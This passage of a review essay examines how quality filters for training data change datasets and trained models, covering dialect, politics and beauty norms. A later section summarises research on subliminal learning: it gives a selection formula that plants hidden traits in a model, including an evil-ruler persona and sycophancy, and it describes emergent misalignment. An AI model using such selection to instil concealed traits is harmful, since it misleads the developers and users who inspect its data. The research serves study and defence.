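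The order of selection matters too. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, a model's owner selects first and the public second in every round. If the two share any favourite pictures, only those survive. If they share none, the public chooses among the owner's favourites. That last result depends on how the model carries each side's choices forward. If both selections reweighted the data in full, the two rewards would add, and a compromise that was neither side's first choice could win.

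Ordinary filters that combine several scorers must also set how many high scores a document needs. Nemotron-CC requires one, while Ali and colleagues' filter requires three. Requiring agreement narrows the data even when no scorer's own threshold is strict.

Other models allow tastes to change or include more than one generator. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users gradually come to like what the generator shows them. A kind of picture with a large enough early lead then becomes permanently dominant, so the outcome depends on the starting point. Enough real data again leads to one stable mix regardless of the starting point. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's output and finds that more human selection for one can leave it less aligned with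 its own users. These results are mostly mathematical, with small experiments. They identify what would drive a runaway preference, but no one has measured such a loop in a deployed foundation model.

### The documented filters compared

The table converts each filter's measured skew into an implied gap, which adjusts for different keep rates. The figure for GPT-3's filter comes from Lucy and colleagues' replica, and the one for FineWeb-Edu comes from Wettig and colleagues' test on another web collection. The gaps can't be used to rank the filters by bias, because each audit compared different groups and some of these pairs are the most extreme the auditors found. The size of the rater pool doesn't predict the gap in any obvious way. CLIP filtering has no raters and still separates English captions from others by 0.8 standard deviations.

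| Filter | Who supplied the judgments | Items scored | Keep rate | Measured skew | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's classifier | Reddit voters (number unknown) and developers who chose books and Wikipedia | 45 terabytes; number of pages unknown | About 1.3% by size | News correspondents' pages passed 3.8 times as often as average, at a 10% keep rate | 1.0 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 294 Discord volunteers, 18 logo raters and an unknown number of photographers | 2.37 billion images | 25% for Stable Diffusion; 0.026% at 6.5 | European paintings passed 6.8 times as often as photographs at 6.5 | 0.7 |
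| CLIP filtering | No quality raters | 12.8 million pairs in the audit | 30% | English captions passed 2.4 times as often as others | 0.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu | One language model, following a few developers' prompt | 15 trillion tokens; number of pages unknown | 9% | History passed about 30 times as often as fashion, at a 15% keep rate | 2.3 |
| DataComp-LM | Reddit voters and AI models (numbers unknown) | Unknown; the raw pool had 200 billion documents | 10% of cleaned pages | Unknown | Unknown |
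| Ali and colleagues' filter for 35 languages | Three language models, chosen with the help of 15 people's ratings | Unknown | Unknown as a share of all pages | Unknown | Unknown |

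## What the filters change in the trained models

Pass rates measure how a filter changes a dataset, but not what a model learns from the filtered data. For text, FineWeb-Edu's developers came closest to a controlled test of what the model learns.

### How well two models predict other people's writing

Besides comparing benchmark scores, Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models on text from dozens of sources:

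perplexity = e^(average of −log P)

Here P is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English tweets | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |
| White-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
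| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
| A "pick-up artist" forum | 25.1 | 33.3 | +32% |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +8% |
| Wikipedia as a whole | 8.7 | 8.6 | −2% |
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | −16% |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |

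The filter made the model much worse at predicting African American English, but most of that decline has little to do with dialect. The logarithm of perplexity, which training minimizes, rose by 0.85 for African American tweets and 0.67 for white-aligned tweets. About four-fifths of the increase was therefore common to both groups, presumably because educational pages contain so little casual writing. The rest widened an existing gap, with the perplexity of African American tweets going from 2.5 times that of white-aligned tweets in the FineWeb model to 3.0 times in the FineWeb-Edu model.

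In the Wikipedia rows, the filtered model was better on mathematics, physics and history and worse on entertainment, sport and games. A preference for school subjects in the training data therefore shows up in the model even on Wikipedia, where articles are all written in much the same way. The gains and losses nearly cancel out. On a second copy of Wikipedia, the unfiltered model was slightly ahead (12.0 against 12.2).

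This is strong evidence that a quality filter changes a model, because little besides the filter differs and the gaps on tweets are far too large to be chance. It is more limited evidence about what users would notice, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not what it writes or how well it understands a question. Penedo and colleagues also chose not to remove any test text from the training data, because they wanted to see what each dataset covered, so some of the low figures may reflect pages a model was trained on. Some losses are also not harms, since the unfiltered model was better at predicting 4chan and several misogynist forums, an ability many developers would gladly give up.

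### What other filter experiments measure

Most experiments that vary only the filter measure only task accuracy. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (the Romanian study) continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on filtered and unfiltered Romanian pages, then compared the results on translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Seto and colleagues, using 1.3-billion-parameter models, found that accuracy was 6 percent higher with the highest-quality data than with the lowest. Neither result shows whether filtering makes models less accurate on questions about local life. Sabolčec and colleagues tested cultural knowledge, but they compared learned filters with one another.

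No published experiment seems to vary only a text quality filter and then measure political leaning, stated values or performance on questions written in dialect. An early precedent, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023), studied how the age, subject coverage, quality and toxicity of pretraining data affect models. According to a summary in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the study found that filtering out toxic text made unsafe output less common but lowered benchmark scores. This is a clear case of a filter changing a model's behaviour, though the filter was aimed at that behaviour.

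Newer work suggests that large models may not need the filter at all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) examines training with plentiful computing power and scarce data. Unfiltered data hurt models trained with little computing power, but large models that trained for long enough caught up, and even benefited from nominally poor text. Mohri concludes that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". *FineVision* (2025), which introduces a dataset of pictures and text, also reports that filtering by its own prompt-based quality scores generally failed to improve on unfiltered data, though it makes no claim about other filters. If Mohri's result holds for the largest models, their developers will have less reason to filter training data strictly, though developers with little computing power will still have reason to do so.

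### Dialect and politics in finished models

Trained models do worse with African American English, as one would expect if filters had removed it from the training data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models from four families, including GPT-5.5, reasoning problems in both Standard American English and African American English. Every family did worse on the African American English versions.

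Yang then tested one possible cause of the accuracy gap, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and tends to split dialect spellings into more of them. When Yang made nine smaller models process the problems character by character instead, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Yang also calculated how training on each problem would adjust a model's weights. The adjustments for two versions of the same problem were less alike than those for two unrelated documents in standard English.

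This suggests that standard English can't fully replace dialect in training data, and that removing dialect pages therefore does some harm. But Yang did not train models with and without a filter. African American English is rare even in lightly filtered web data, so the gap might have been nearly as large without any filtering.

There was some reason to expect a political effect, since GPT-3's classifier gave lower scores to school newspapers in more Republican areas. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used two language models to sort samples of documents from three open models' training data into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral.

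| Dataset | How developers selected it | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Web part filtered by a GPT-3-style classifier, plus other sources | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Rules, no learned quality filter | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Learned quality classifier | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Smaller and more selective, for late pretraining | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | Examples of how an assistant should answer | 6.28 |
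| Olmo 3 preference data | Pairs of better and worse answers | 4.46 |

A dataset's political balance doesn't follow how strictly it was filtered. The Pile, which used a GPT-3-style classifier, leans furthest left of the four pretraining sets, but RefinedWeb, which has no learned quality filter, leans further left than Dolma 3, which has one. These datasets differ in their sources, which could hide a modest effect of filtering in either direction. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining sets take very similar stances on eight policy issues, and suggest that differences in curation have little effect on a dataset's overall politics.

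The same study found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the data and those of the models trained on it. This supports the general idea that models pick up opinions from their data. However, the correlation covers only eight issues, and some agreement would appear anyway if both web text and model outputs tend to support popular positions such as protecting the environment.

The cause is even harder to find from a finished chatbot alone, because a developer may filter again after training. If a chatbot avoids talking about transgender people, the cause could be missing training data, a guardrail (a model that blocks harmful prompts or answers while a system is in use), or both. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails alongside four filters for toxic or sexual text. Among sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged, a word list used for C4 flagged 77 percent of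 those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged 68 and 44 percent.

### Image generators and beauty norms

To isolate the effect of an aesthetic filter, researchers could train two image generators on equal numbers of pictures with similar captions, one set chosen by aesthetic score and the other at random. They would compare the generators before any tuning on human preferences. A rougher test is possible with early checkpoints of Stable Diffusion (copies saved at different points in training), because LAION chose only one of the three training subsets by predicted beauty. But later checkpoints have also trained for longer, and the subsets may differ in more than beauty.

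The evidence is better for CLIP filtering, because Wang and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with models trained on randomly selected data. But those models matched pictures with text and did not generate images, so the comparison doesn't show how filtering affects image style.

Studies of AI-generated images of people find a narrow range of looks. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues generated 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite from descriptions of men, women and non-binary people with attractive, unattractive or neutral features. Women and non-binary social media users rated 1,200 of them. The researchers report that 86.5 percent of the images showed people with lighter skin, and that raters placed 74 percent in a younger age group. About 22 percent contained explicit content, which was more common when the prompt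 described "ugly" features, such as a wide nose.

These figures can't show what an aesthetic filter did, because Dinkar and colleagues had no generator without one for comparison. Some of the skew may come from the prompts. The example template for eye colour offers blue, green, grey and two shades of brown, and a request for blue eyes makes light skin more likely. For three-quarters of the images, a language model first expanded the prompt and could have added its own stereotypes.

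LAION's predictor is unlikely to have caused the skin-tone result, because skin tone had little effect on its scores in Xu's test on real photographs. Captions are a more plausible cause. They seldom mention that the people in a picture are white, so a generator may learn to draw white people when a prompt doesn't specify race.

Guo and colleagues instead attribute demographic bias mainly to pretraining data, and aesthetic bias to later tuning, when developers deliberately train a generator towards human preferences. The first claim fits the evidence on captions, but the second doesn't account for generators like Stable Diffusion, whose developers had already selected pictures by predicted beauty during pretraining. Guo and colleagues show experimentally that later tuning can strongly affect style, but they didn't test how much of that style was present before tuning.

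### Traits that selection can carry unseen

Someone reading the data could in principle notice the missing dialect or the surplus of school subjects, but in some recent experiments models picked up traits from data that nobody would spot that way.

In *Subliminal Learning*, the best-known case, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers then preferred owls too. According to Nature Asia, the researchers cautioned that favourite animals are simple traits and that the mechanism is unclear. Unlike a filter, which only chooses among existing texts, the teacher wrote the data itself.

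Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced a similar effect by selection alone. They started with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each item has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They then gave a model a standing instruction s, such as always to answer in Spanish, and scored each item by how much the instruction strengthened the model's preference for r⁺:

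w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

If the model assigns the preferred response four times the probability of the rejected one without the instruction, and five times with it, the score is log 5 − log 4, or about 0.22. The researchers kept the items with the highest scores and trained another model on them, without the instruction. That model answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The method also worked for a favourite animal and for the persona of an evil ruler, and the effect carried over to other model families. According to lecture notes on this work by Syla and Li (2026), the researchers had removed items directly related to the trait.

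Their explanation is that each training example pushes a model slightly in many directions, so almost any example has a tiny, accidental correlation with traits such as loving owls or speaking Spanish. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the model by 0.01 towards or away from a trait. In a random sample, most of the pushes cancel out, leaving a total of about 1 in either direction. If someone selects examples that all push the same way, the total is 100.

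*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subsets chosen with this method made several student models more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) or more misaligned than random subsets of the same data did. The difference must therefore come from how the subsets were selected.

A quality filter also scores every item and keeps the top fraction, so the same arithmetic could apply to it. A linear scorer like FineWeb-Edu's favours one direction in embedding space, and therefore any feature correlated with that direction. But the experiments don't show that ordinary filters pass on their raters' unrelated traits. Aden-Ali and colleagues built their score from the trait itself by comparing the model's preferences with and without the instruction. Llama 3 had no such instruction when it rated pages for FineWeb-Edu, so there is no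 obvious reason for the pages' small effects to add up to any trait other than those associated with educational writing.

Aden-Ali and colleagues also trained differently, fine-tuning finished models on pairs of answers. Syla and Li describe the effect as amplifying tendencies that such models already have. A model at the start of pretraining does not yet have these tendencies.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the training method strongly affects how much of a teacher model's trait passes to a student model. They trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time when all its weights could change freely, and 87 percent of the time when the researchers allowed only a very small set of changes. Restricting the changes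 also tended to increase transfer from selected preference data, where the trait transferred at all.

Pretraining changes all of a model's weights, which on this evidence should weaken the effect. But Feng and colleagues also found that more unique number sequences strengthened the effect, and pretraining uses far more data than any of these experiments. They mention that language models now filter pretraining data, but they did not test such a filter. A direct test would give two copies of the same model different traits, have both rate web pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and train a new model on each copy's selected pages.

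### Unpopular tastes and bad behaviour

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other areas. The model then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9 percent of questions in a standard test for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior caused by narrow training. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, had a notably smaller effect. Woodruff found the same pattern with a Qwen model.

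What the model learned is less clear. One commenter on the post asked how to tell a model that says evil things from one that says unpopular things, since many opinions are both. Another later reported that training on a very different kind of odd data also caused misalignment, which would make taste one of many triggers.

Woodruff's experiment is weak evidence about data filters, because Woodruff trained an assistant to state tastes as its own, whereas a filter changes which pages or pictures a model sees. Most aesthetic filters also favour what many people like, so they resemble Woodruff's control more than the dataset that caused problems. The experiment is better evidence that a model's tastes and its other values are connected, and that a developer who trains one may accidentally shift the other.

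### Whether later training overrides the filter

After pretraining, developers train a model on instructions and human preferences, which may undo much of the filter's effect. Penedo and colleagues tested their models before any such training, so the perplexity comparison can't rule this out.

Later training can change what a model expresses. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) found that fine-tuning on books markedly changed how models described people. Llama 3 70B mentioned Christianity and Islam less often afterwards, while Gemini mentioned both more often. The paper concludes that the fine-tuning data matters more than the model's design. The opposite shifts fit that conclusion if Llama originally mentioned these religions more often than the books do and Gemini less often, but they could also mean that earlier training still influenced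 the result.

Ceron and colleagues report that a model's political stances still match its pretraining data after later training. This is only weak evidence that later training doesn't overwrite the effects of pretraining, because Olmo 3's instruction and preference data lean further left than its pretraining data and so were unlikely to reverse the earlier lean.

Missing knowledge seems harder to repair than opinions or tone. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested models fine-tuned for Indian languages. The models still answered questions about American culture better than questions about Indian culture, and the fine-tuning did not reliably add local knowledge. *Marco-MoE* (2026) reports better results from a last stage of pretraining in which AI-written questions about regional culture made up almost 10 percent of the data. The model consistently improved on tests of local knowledge, though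 some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Neither study involved a quality filter, but together they suggest that later training restores a lost subject only if developers include that subject in the training data.

Preference training doesn't reliably correct bias against dialect either. Yang found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated words used only in African American English, but often penalised the dialect in full answers, depending on the task and the model.

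The FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models are public, so researchers could test the objection at modest cost by giving both the same instruction training and comparing how well they handle questions in dialect or about everyday life. Simple questions would work better, because both models have only 1.71 billion parameters and might do too badly on hard reasoning problems to show a difference.
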